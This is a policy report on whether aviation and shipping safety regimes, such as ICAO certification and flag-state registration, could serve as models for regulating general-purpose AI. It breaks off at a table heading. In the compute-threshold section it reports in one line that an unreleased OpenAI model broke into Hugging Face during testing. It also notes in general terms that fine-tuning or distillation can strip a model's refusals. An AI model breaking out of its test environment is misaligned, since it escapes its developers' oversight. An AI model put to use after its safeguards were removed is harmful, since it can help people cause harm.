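# Why aviation and shipping safety regimes may not transfer to general-purpose AI

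## How aviation and shipping rules work, and who wants them for AI

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It sets standards under the Chicago Convention, a treaty signed in December 1944 that now has 193 member states. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping, and states make their shipping safety treaties under it. Since 2023, researchers, ministers and the head of at least one large AI company have cited aviation, and sometimes shipping, as a model for rules on advanced artificial intelligence. They have different models in mind, since an "ICAO for AI" could be a set of agreed standards, a licensing office, an accident investigator or a corps of inspectors. ICAO itself writes standards and leaves licensing and enforcement to governments.

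### From standard to refusal

Both regimes work in four steps. States agree on a standard. A national authority checks a ship or aircraft against it and issues a certificate. Other states recognise the certificate, so the same aircraft doesn't have to be inspected again in every country it flies to. A state may refuse entry if the certificate is missing or if the state doesn't trust the authority that issued it.

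David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) makes rules in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection on what existing international bodies could teach AI policy. ICAO's 19-member Air Navigation Commission gives a safety problem to one of its technical panels, which drafts a standard. Two-thirds of ICAO's 36-state Council must then approve the draft, and member states have three months to object. Unless a majority objects, the standard takes effect four months after the Council adopts it, so ICAO can add standards without a new treaty each time. A state that intends to depart from a standard can notify ICAO of a "difference". ICAO also issues recommended practices, which states should try to follow but need not.

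None of this affects an airline until its government writes the standard into national law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator, does most of this work. The national authority also approves each aircraft design with a type certificate and then clears individual aircraft to fly. Each aircraft is registered in one country, its state of registry, and has that country's nationality.

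Countries accept each other's aviation approvals only under certain conditions. The United States and the European Union have agreed that their aviation rules are compatible enough for each side to accept the other's approvals. Heffernan and Schwartz point out that if a country departs from a standard, other states may in time withhold approval from its airlines, which gives it a good reason to comply again. The EU keeps a blacklist of airlines with serious safety deficiencies, and the FAA restricts airlines from countries whose oversight it finds below ICAO's standards.

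Shipping has a similar system with different terms. Its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), sets uniform standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. A ship's flag state, the country whose nationality it has, must oversee the ship and ensure it has the required certificates, which other states accept. But a country whose port the ship enters may send inspectors aboard and detain the ship if they find it unsafe, a practice called port state control. A detained ship earns nothing, so its owner has to satisfy port states as well as the flag state.

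Neither ICAO nor the IMO licenses airlines, pilots or ships, and neither can ground or fine them. ICAO is "not a global regulator" (Global Issues, *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, 2021) and cannot close a country's airspace or condemn an airline for poor safety. ICAO says the state that controls the airspace over a war zone must warn airlines of the danger and restrict traffic if necessary. When the Boeing 737 MAX turned out to have safety problems, it was up to individual governments to ground it. ICAO audits states but not airlines, and its Assembly can suspend the vote of a state that defaults on its obligations under the Convention.

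Leaving enforcement to governments has made it uneven. On 27 October 2026 ICAO reported that countries' enforcement of the Rules of the Air, the basic traffic rules for aircraft, was "inconsistent" and often badly coordinated. According to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026), the agency's Legal Committee proposed a guidance document and a platform on which countries could notify each other of possible violations. ICAO can do little more than that.

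Julia Morse, a political scientist who contributed to the same Microsoft collection, describes ICAO as a body that sets standards and leaves enforcement to others. She warns that this only works if those others have clear incentives to punish violations. In aviation, governments have that incentive because an unsafe foreign aircraft could crash on their soil with their citizens aboard. An AI version would need governments with a similar incentive and a practical way to act on it.

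### What a general-purpose AI model is

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are a familiar example. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

Developers build such a model mostly by training it. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and feed it huge quantities of text and other data. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the network slightly better at predicting what comes next. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and decline some requests. Engineers measure the total calculation involved, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs need data centres full of specialised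 chips.

Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, which are stored as files. Anyone with a copy of these files and the necessary hardware can run the model.

Many companies keep a model's weights on their own or rented cloud servers and let customers send requests over the internet. The company can then monitor requests, cut off a user, change the model or withdraw it. Other models are open-weight, which means anyone may download and copy the weights, whereas an airline that wants a second aircraft has to buy one. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, retrain it (which can strip out the safeguards) and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

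Borders also matter less for AI. In an example from Microsoft, a company develops an AI system in one country, someone in a second country misuses it, and it harms people in a third. An aircraft can also pass through three jurisdictions, but it has to physically enter each one.

### Who wants what

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal, with eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It sketched four kinds of international institution. One, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. A footnote compared it to ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. These bodies have very different powers. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites,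 and the agency can report a state to the UN Security Council, while ICAO has no such powers over aircraft makers. The paper therefore borrowed the general idea of international standards but left open how much power would back them. It also identified two difficulties that remain: standards would struggle to keep up with the technology, and it was unclear what would lead states to take part.

The proposals from 2026 are more specific. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei called for a US regulator modelled on the FAA. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so the rules would apply to his own company as well as its competitors. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of training compute in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up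 the other dangers. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Either a public agency or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing.

Amodei wants AI rules to include equivalents of aviation's certification before first flight and its power to ground aircraft. He limits the comparison with aircraft to the current stage of AI, and adds that the most powerful systems may soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material. His international plan is not much like ICAO, whose members include China and Russia. He proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible safety standards, whose members would share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

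Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, made a looser comparison in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* reported her argument that neither passengers nor crew would board an aircraft without the thousands of standards for building and servicing aircraft and for running airports and airspace. She wrote that AI would in time need "similar set-ups". She was concerned with public trust, and the measures she named were test tools, a national safety institute, guidance for companies and an international research forum, none of which has the force of an aviation certificate. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to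 strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

In November 2026, Pablo Angulo Troconis and Claire Melamed argued for what they called an "ICAO for AI". Their essay, *Look to the Skies*, ran in [Re]Group Playbook, a newsletter that Mark Leon Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, describes as a Substack from the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN but is not part of it. The authors' names appear in [Re]Group Playbook's *You Gotta Improvise On Something*, a companion post from the same week.

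Angulo Troconis and Melamed take their lesson for AI from the 1944 aviation negotiations in Chicago. The American delegation wanted open skies for its large aircraft industry, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two governments never fully settled the matter, and countries have traded landing rights in bilateral deals ever since. But the technical subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. Angulo Troconis and Melamed would likewise have all countries work on common safety rules for AI and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. They also want companies to report failures without fear of blame.

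This division may not hold. Amodei's coalition would reward members with chips and deny them to outsiders, which ties together the things Angulo Troconis and Melamed want to keep apart. If access to chips proves to be the strongest way to enforce safety rules, a safety agency that has to leave chips alone will be weak. Angulo Troconis and Melamed also reject nuclear-style verification as nearly impossible for AI, because people can easily copy software, modify it and share it across borders. The same objection applies to their aviation model, since recognition and refusal in aviation both concern a machine that can only be in one place at a time. They do concede that no analogy fits AI perfectly.

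### A national regulator and an international agency

An FAA for AI and an ICAO for AI would be different institutions, and an argument for one does not establish the need for the other. The FAA can order a nationwide ground stop on its own authority, which ICAO cannot do. In November 2026, after bad data disrupted American radar and radio links, the FAA ordered the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 3,500 aircraft landed safely over four hours, according to [Re]Group Playbook.

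A national AI regulator could likewise block a model's release in its own country without a treaty. The case for such a regulator depends on whether the tests find real dangers and whether the government can make companies obey. Even if both conditions are met, the regulator would still not cover a model that a company in another country trains and puts on the internet for anyone to download.

An international agency needs much more. Governments have to agree on a standard, then trust each other's certificates and be able to keep out a model that has none. Angulo Troconis and Melamed observe that firms that want to audit AI models still lack a globally recognised benchmark to audit against. But some arguments for common standards have little to do with danger. Angulo Troconis and Melamed cite a report in which the International Chamber of Commerce complains that companies already face higher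 costs because AI standards differ between countries. A shared rulebook would help lower those costs even if no country ever turned a model away, but it would be a trade measure, and its success would be very weak evidence of safety.

Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, can imagine a UN treaty on AI and an agency like ICAO in time. But in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, he said that no one disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, while there is little agreement on how far to put safety first in AI. He thinks the United States and China have to move first, and that a global effort without them is "bound to fail".

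Aviation's history is mildly encouraging here, because aircraft crossed borders under national laws, bilateral agreements and a 1919 convention well before ICAO was established in 1947. National regulators could come first for AI as well, but an international regime might not follow. The states that created one for aviation already agreed that crashes were bad for everyone.

### The case against copying

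Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. The paper credits ICAO and the IMO with making transport safer through common standards, incident investigation and continuing checks on aircraft and ships, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". AI systems generate new content, act with some autonomy, keep evolving and affect many fields at once. As a result, their risks spread further, their chains of effects are longer, and it is harder to say where a rule should begin and end.

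They add that international rule-making usually takes years, while AI systems change by the month or even the week. By that measure, even the four months between ICAO adopting a rule and the rule taking effect would look slow, and that doesn't include the time spent drafting it.

The "cannot simply replicate" verdict is plausible but very general, and it leaves plenty of room for replicating parts of the existing regimes. Zeng and colleagues apply it in a single paragraph to nuclear, climate, trade and health bodies as well as to transport, without indicating which step of the aviation or shipping regime would fail for AI. They would even keep one step. Later in the study they urge major economies to recognise each other's test results and certifications for high-risk uses of AI, which is roughly the recognition step in aviation.

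How much depends on what the chain needs in order to work. In aviation and shipping it relies on five conditions, and general-purpose AI may meet, lack or find a substitute for any of them:

- Registered physical objects: each aircraft or ship is a distinct thing that a state can enter on a register.
- A responsible state: one government answers for the safety oversight of each aircraft or ship.
- Points of control: there are places or suppliers that the thing must pass through and where a state can stop it.
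- Narrow, testable uses: an authority knows what the thing is for and can test whether it is safe for that.
- Informative accident counts: accidents, set against exposure such as departures or flight hours, show whether the rules work.

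## Registering aircraft and ships, and identifying an AI model

An airworthiness certificate is useful only if an inspector can tell which aircraft it belongs to. Aviation and shipping have long used serial numbers, registers and painted marks to identify each aircraft and ship, and most of their other rules depend on this. AI regulators have not yet agreed on how to identify a model.

### How transport keeps track of aircraft and ships

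A manufacturer gives each aircraft a serial number. The owner then enters the aircraft on one country's register, and that country issues the registration mark on the fuselage. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention, 1944) sets out the registration rules in Articles 17 to 21. An aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once, but its owner may move it from one register to another. It must display its marks on international flights. If any member state asks who owns a particular aircraft, the country of registration must provide that information.

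The one-register rule is older than ICAO. The 1919 air convention contains the rule in the same words and also required states to exchange their register entries every month, according to the text published online by the Czech Chamber of Deputies.

Certificates and inspections depend on this identity. Under the United Nations text, the state of registry issues the airworthiness certificate or validates one issued by another state, and other states must accept it if it was issued under requirements that meet the agreed minimum. The aircraft carries its registration certificate, airworthiness certificate and a log book. At a foreign airport, officials may search the aircraft and ask to see these papers. If the mark on the fuselage matches the papers, they know that some authority has examined this particular machine. Governments also use these records to withdraw aircraft from service. When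 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, they could list every one on their registers and contact its owner.

The system fails when two countries register the same aircraft. According to Aviation News Online's *ICAO Council reviews dual registration of commercial aircraft by Russian Federation*, the Council considered the case of aircraft operating in Russia while on two registers. One of the concerns was whether their airworthiness certificates were still valid internationally. A second registration leaves other states unsure which country's certificate counts, even though the aircraft itself is physically unchanged.

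Ships change names and flags, so in 1987 the IMO introduced a seven-digit number that stays with a ship for life, even if its owner or type also changes. The IMO (2025) set out the current scheme in a December 2025 resolution. The number is compulsory for cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage and above and passenger ships of 100 gross tonnage and above. It appears on the ship's certificates and is permanently marked on the ship. An IMO database records whether each ship is "in service", meaning that it has the certificates it needs for voyages, and lists ships that member states have declared fraudulently registered. Owners and operating companies also have permanent numbers.

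Identifying ships reliably takes constant work, even though they have steel hulls. The scheme did not include periodic database checks by flag states until the 2025 resolution, 38 years after the numbers were introduced.

The IMO also had to decide which part of a ship determines its identity, because a shipyard can cut a vessel in half and add a new middle. In an older description of the scheme, the IMO attached the number to the part of the hull that encloses the machinery space, even if a yard later adds other sections. The choice is slightly arbitrary, but it works because a ship has only one such part.

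Aviation regulators also control changes to an aircraft after they first certify it. In the United States, anyone other than the manufacturer needs a supplemental type certificate from the FAA to make a major change to a design. Whoever does the work records it in that aircraft's papers. The original certificate and the record of changes together describe the aircraft in its current form.

### What should count as one model

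An AI regulator would need its own version of the hull rule. The most literal version would identify a model by its file of weights. A program can compute a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes. But changing one weight out of many billions changes the hash completely, while the model behaves as before. A certificate tied to the hash would lapse after trivial edits, and anyone could evade a ban on a particular file in seconds by making one.

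A looser choice is to treat everything that descends from one large training run as a single model. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, does this because there are potentially very many variants and they are difficult to track. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch concedes that some variants could be significant in their own right. R1 was, because the extra training turned a conventional model into one that works through problems at length before it answers, and a safety test of V3 would have missed that change.

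A regulator could instead certify the whole product, including the filters, hidden instructions and tools that a company adds around the weights. This would work fairly well for a chatbot on a company's website, but not for a downloaded model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the rest.

### One airliner and one open-weight model

Suppose an airline sells an old passenger jet to a cargo carrier, which has it converted into a freighter. Mechanics take out the seats, cut a large door in the side and strengthen the floor. The regulator approves the new design, inspectors check the work, and the records for that serial number show the change. Even if the jet gets a new owner, registration mark and country in the same month, it is still one aircraft with one set of papers. It will probably never be converted like this again.

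No regulator has certified Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, but suppose one had. The certificate records that the model refuses to help with certain dangerous tasks and that, even when testers push it, it lacks the skill for certain others. The model then goes through five routine changes.

When thousands of people download a model's weights, every copy is identical, so both findings hold for all of them. In this respect, a certificate for the original is more informative than a certificate for one aircraft in a fleet. But revoking the certificate doesn't stop people from running the copies, because the regulator has no list of them and the people who hold them don't need the certificate.

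**Fine-tuning** means training a copy of the model further on a small set of examples. After this step, the original certificate is no longer informative. Its finding about refusals is the first to become unreliable, because retraining can remove safeguards. Its finding about missing skills is more likely to hold, but the new examples may teach exactly the skill that was missing. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and a company that teaches the model its house style has probably made nothing worse, but someone has to test the new version to tell whether it is harmless or dangerous.

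To save memory, a user compresses the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file from about 810 gigabytes to about 200. The model usually behaves much the same, but the rounding changes weights throughout it, and only testing can show whether it still refuses the requests it refused before.

A user can merge two fine-tuned versions of a model, for instance by averaging their corresponding weights. The merged model has two parents, and testing either parent does not test the combination. The hull rule does not cover this case, because shipbuilding has no equivalent of averaging two models.

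In distillation, a developer uses a model's answers to train a much smaller one. The smaller model may contain none of the original weights, so comparing the two files won't show that one was trained on the other's answers. The smaller model can learn some of the larger model's skills without learning to refuse the requests the larger one refuses.

Regulators could approve modified models one at a time, as they do when passenger aircraft are converted to freighters. That would suit a bank that wants to show its customers a certificate, but it would not reach an anonymous user who doesn't want one. An unapproved freighter conversion can be detected because the aircraft has a large new door in its side and no approval papers, whereas a modified model file looks like any other from the outside.

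Testers could make the certificate last longer by first fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks themselves and basing the certificate on the most dangerous version they can produce. This is a sensible precaution, but the result depends on the testers' data and methods at the time, and they can't recall the model if someone finds a better fine-tuning method a year later.

### Training compute as a substitute

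Because a finished model is so hard to identify, legislators have turned to how it was trained. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 52, the developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

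A common rule of thumb gives the amount of compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are fragments of words. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure and is nearly four times the EU threshold. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes only about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the original amount. Training a distilled model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/200 of the threshold.

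If a law counts only the compute used in new training, the fine-tuned version and the distilled one both fall below the threshold. A law can instead add that compute to the original model's total, as California's SB 53 does for retraining, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). If the EU counted this way, every fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B would be above 10^25 FLOP, so the rules would cover many harmless versions along with the dangerous ones. The distilled model would still fall below the threshold if the law counted only its own training. Epoch AI reported that early discussion of the EU Act pointed to a compromise, under which fine-tuned versions need no separate treatment unless they significantly modify the risk. Someone would have to test them to find out whether they do, and a threshold is meant to limit how many models need testing.

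#### How many models are above the line

The most recent published count found for this report is Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes fall below that threshold but cannot rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher.

Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. These figures cover only notable, publicly known models and leave out variants that share a training run.

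Knowing which models belong on a register is harder than keeping one. A regulator could easily manage 200 entries, or even 500, since aviation authorities manage far more aircraft. But Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its scores on standard tests, using the relationship between scores and compute in models for which it has both. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of them, Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, well above it. An error of that size would determine whether a company has legal duties, even though it hardly matters for a chart of industry trends.

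Regulators therefore depend on what developers report. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States, under a since-revoked 2023 executive order, built an independent way to check the reported figures or discover unreported training runs. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Publishing a summary is a different duty from notification, but these companies' failure to do it is a reason not to assume that companies notify reliably.

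Huxiu notes that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore debatable whether the Act covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in the summer of 2026. A prototype airliner, by contrast, needs a registration and permission to fly before its first test flight. Illinois has written a law that mentions development as well as release, but according to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties in the new state laws still begin at deployment.

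#### Is compute still a good proxy?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training compute. When assessing Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Epoch AI declined to infer the model's compute from its test scores, because a newer model can reach the same scores with less compute than the older models Epoch used for comparison.

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model use more compute each time it answers, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 do. This extra compute doesn't count as training compute, so Epoch could not estimate either model's training compute from its scores. Epoch thinks the small versions, such as o3-mini, probably fell below 10^25 FLOP. Users can often choose how much run-time compute to buy, so the same weights may do better next year than they did in the regulator's test.

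Ansari cites research that found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months. The EU's fixed threshold therefore catches more and more large models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses small models that have become capable.

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably answer some of these objections. Ansari summarises their case that large training runs need buildings full of power-hungry hardware, that states can restrict access to the chips, and that compute is a number a law can use. Heim and colleagues, whom he cites, argue that data, algorithms and trained models are all harder to govern. A threshold also only has to identify the developers a regulator should examine first, not measure danger, and test performance does still tend to rise with training compute. Legislators can also change the threshold. Erben and colleagues, also cited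 by Ansari, recommend 10^26 FLOP with periodic reviews. The EU Act allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically.

Raising the compute threshold would exempt the ordinary large models, but it would also exempt more small, capable ones. Defenders of the threshold are right that compute is a good way to find the next frontier model, especially since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But compute can't replace a serial number, because a regulator can learn from it that Meta trained something large in 2024, but not which of the files now in circulation come from that training run or what their owners have done to them.

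### Versioned models on a company's own servers

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can offer something much closer to an aircraft record. A regulator could require it to number each version, store the hash, keep old versions for investigators and seek approval before any major retraining. Of the substitutes, this comes closest to how aviation handles modifications. Because outsiders would have no copies, they could not modify the model or keep using a version after it was withdrawn.

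The version number would have to cover more than the weights, because a company can change a model's behaviour by rewriting its hidden instructions or loosening a filter. Someone would also have to decide which changes are large enough to need approval. Aviation regulators make the same judgement about repairs and conversions, but AI companies change their products much more often than airlines rebuild aircraft.

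An airport inspector can check the record against the aircraft itself, but a customer who sends a request over the internet cannot see which weights produced the reply. Unless inspectors had access to the servers, the regulator would have to rely on the company's own logs. The arrangement also depends on the company keeping the weights secure. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn that people might copy proprietary systems against their creators' wishes. A stolen model could go through the same changes as Llama, and the thief would have good reason to hide its origin.

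### Registers of AI chips

Trager and colleagues also recommend that governments explore a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip. The comparison with aircraft works well here because a chip is also a physical object that can have a serial number and can only be in one place at a time. The Chicago Convention's rules on transferring a registration and reporting an owner could carry over with few changes.

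The register would show who is able to train a large model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If a developer gets 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips can perform 10^25 operations (FLOP) in about a month, while 300 chips need more than two and a half years. A regulator with a reliable register could therefore ignore most owners and question the few with large clusters, including any that had reported no large training runs.

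The regulator still could not tell what those clusters had been doing. One chip may help to train many models, and a frontier model needs thousands of chips, so a chip register would be more like a list of shipyards than a list of ships. To connect the chips to a particular training run, the regulator would need records of their use. Ansari finds that cloud companies' billing data already includes much of this information for their customers, but not for organisations that run their own hardware. Software can also recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. Such software was right 95% of the time in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

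Meters inside the chips would provide better evidence. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. There are no working prototypes of tamper-resistant meters yet. He cites one estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

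All of this concerns training a model. Trager and colleagues observe that running one takes relatively little computing power by comparison, so firms and states around the world can run even the most advanced systems once they have the weights. The compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B would fit in the memory of four H100s, fewer than one standard server holds. A regulator watching for clusters of 10,000 chips would have no reason to look at a system that small.

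## Which state answers for a ship, an aircraft or an AI model

A registration mark identifies an aircraft and determines which government is responsible for it. A register of AI models or chips could identify them but could not determine which government is responsible, because no treaty gives a model a nationality. Several governments may each have some control over the same model.

### What nationality obliges a state to do

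Under the Chicago Convention, the state of registry has duties that apply wherever the aircraft flies. It must certify the aircraft, license the pilots who fly it abroad or approve their existing licences, and make sure the aircraft obeys the rules of the air. If an airliner registered in Kenya breaks a traffic rule over India, Kenya has to act, although India can also act because the aircraft is in its airspace.

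Leasing complicates this because many airlines rent aircraft from companies abroad, and those aircraft may stay on a register thousands of kilometres from the airline's base. ICAO's members responded with Article 83 bis, an amendment that they adopted in 1980 and that took effect in 1997. It lets the state of registry transfer certain duties by agreement to the state where the airline has its main place of business. These duties cover airworthiness certificates, crew licences, radio licences and compliance with the rules of the air. The state of registry no longer answers for the duties it transfers. Other states must respect the transfer once the agreement is public and registered with ICAO, or once either government has notified them directly, so their inspectors can find out which government is responsible for each duty.

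The arrangement works only while the two governments can rely on each other. Bermuda had transferred some of its duties for Russian-operated jets to Russia. In March 2022, after Western sanctions hit Russian aviation, Bermuda said it could no longer be confident that those jets were airworthy, and it suspended their certificates. Russia put many foreign-owned jets on its own register, and the ICAO Council later reviewed the resulting dual registrations.

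The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets out which state answers for a ship. Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag, and on the high seas it is normally subject to that state's jurisdiction alone. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* summarises Article 94 as requiring the flag state to effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register, have a qualified surveyor check each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and hold an inquiry into certain serious accidents.

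Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, treats the privilege and the duty as a bargain, in which other states do not interfere with a foreign ship on the high seas because its flag state has undertaken to control it. The bargain depends on how well the flag state exercises that control, and shipowners can choose their flag state.

### Open registries and the "genuine link"

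An open registry accepts ships from foreign owners, often with lower taxes and lighter rules. The three largest at the start of 2026 were Liberia, whose ships could carry 447 million tonnes, Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million), according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, they accounted for about 45% of the world fleet's capacity of 2.5 billion tonnes. Greek companies own more shipping capacity than those of any other country, but the newspaper To Vima reported that only 562 of their 5,124 ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025.

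Article 91 sets one limit, that there "must exist a genuine link" between the state and the ship. Nobody has settled what that means. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho traces the phrase to the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafted rules for the sea in the 1950s. The commission left the term undefined because national practice on registration differed so widely. Its 1956 draft made other states' duty to recognise a ship's nationality depend on the link, but governments dropped that clause at a 1958 conference and kept only the requirement that a genuine link exist.

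In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected Guinea's argument that it need not recognise the nationality of the *Saiga*, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that country had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal held that the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state exists to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that a foreign government can't use it to challenge a ship's registration. A government that suspects poor control can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

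Governments have tried to define the "genuine link" more precisely. The United Nations (1986) produced a convention on the conditions for registering ships, but too few states joined for it to take effect. IMO's *Guidelines on the registration of ships* (2026) advise registries to demand proof that a ship has left its previous register, and they warn about "flag hopping", or changing flags repeatedly to avoid oversight. The guidelines are voluntary and don't mention the genuine link. Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* reported that ship registration still has no binding international framework.

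The tribunal's decision is defensible because a strict rule about ownership could have upset the registration of most of the world's tonnage, and ownership doesn't show how well a state supervises its ships. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that Liberia and the Marshall Islands are respected flag states despite their size. A small registry can supervise ships well with a few offices in shipping centres, competent private inspectors and a readiness to strike off bad ships. By the same logic, a small country could supervise a large foreign AI company if it hired good evaluators and was prepared to withdraw its approval.

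Some registries do not want to do the job. Gabon handed its register to a private company based in the United Arab Emirates in 2018. By 2024, the register was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage because it had taken in much of the "shadow fleet", ageing tankers with obscure owners that carry sanctioned oil, mostly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025, apparently without much effect on its business. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other states may disregard a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction if that state knowingly shelters such ships. That would be a bold step, because the 1999 judgment supports the opposite view and it is hard to prove that a government is unwilling rather than careless.

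### Ships that belong to no state

A growing number of ships have no valid registration. They fly a false flag, meaning the country they name never registered them. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), which tracks Russian fuel exports, found that Russia's shadow fleet used Malawi's flag more than any other false flag in 2025. Since June of that year, 24 ships had carried Russian oil under it, although Malawi has no register for such ships.

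CREA's *113 vessels flying a false flag transported EUR 4.7 bn Russian oil* (2025) counted 90 falsely flagged ships in the fleet carrying Russian oil in September 2025, six times as many as in December 2024. The trend since then depends on which ships are counted. The Maritime Executive's *CREA: Europe is Getting Results With Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships* reports 101 in the Russian trade in October 2025 but only 45 at the end of June 2026. Across all trades, the analytics firm Windward tracked 290 tankers using fraudulent registries in the first quarter of 2026 and 275 in the second, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). The IMO's list, which covers every type of ship, rose from 470 at the end of 2025 to 580 by the middle of 2026. It had reached 587 by late November, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships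 Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). Part of that rise may reflect closer scrutiny, since the list depends on what governments find and report.

A false flag has a serious drawback for the shipowner, because a ship without nationality has no flag state to protect it. Warships may board a ship on the high seas if they have reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality. On 1 December 2026, an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on that basis and confirmed from its papers that it had none.

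Some owners have responded by moving their ships to a real flag, Russia's. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) reports that the Russian register grew from 280 ships to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, explains that reflagging to Russia removes European states' best legal ground for stopping these ships. Russian warships have begun escorting shadow-fleet vessels through the English Channel and the Baltic, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026). A powerful flag state unwilling to enforce the rules can be a bigger obstacle than a fictitious registry in Malawi.

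### One model in four countries

Suppose an American company trains a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, runs it on servers in Singapore and sells access to customers in Brazil. One of those customers uses the model to defraud Brazilian pensioners. Each of the four governments has some legal ground to act, as far as its own law gives it the power to do so.

| State | Legal ground | What it could do | Main limit |
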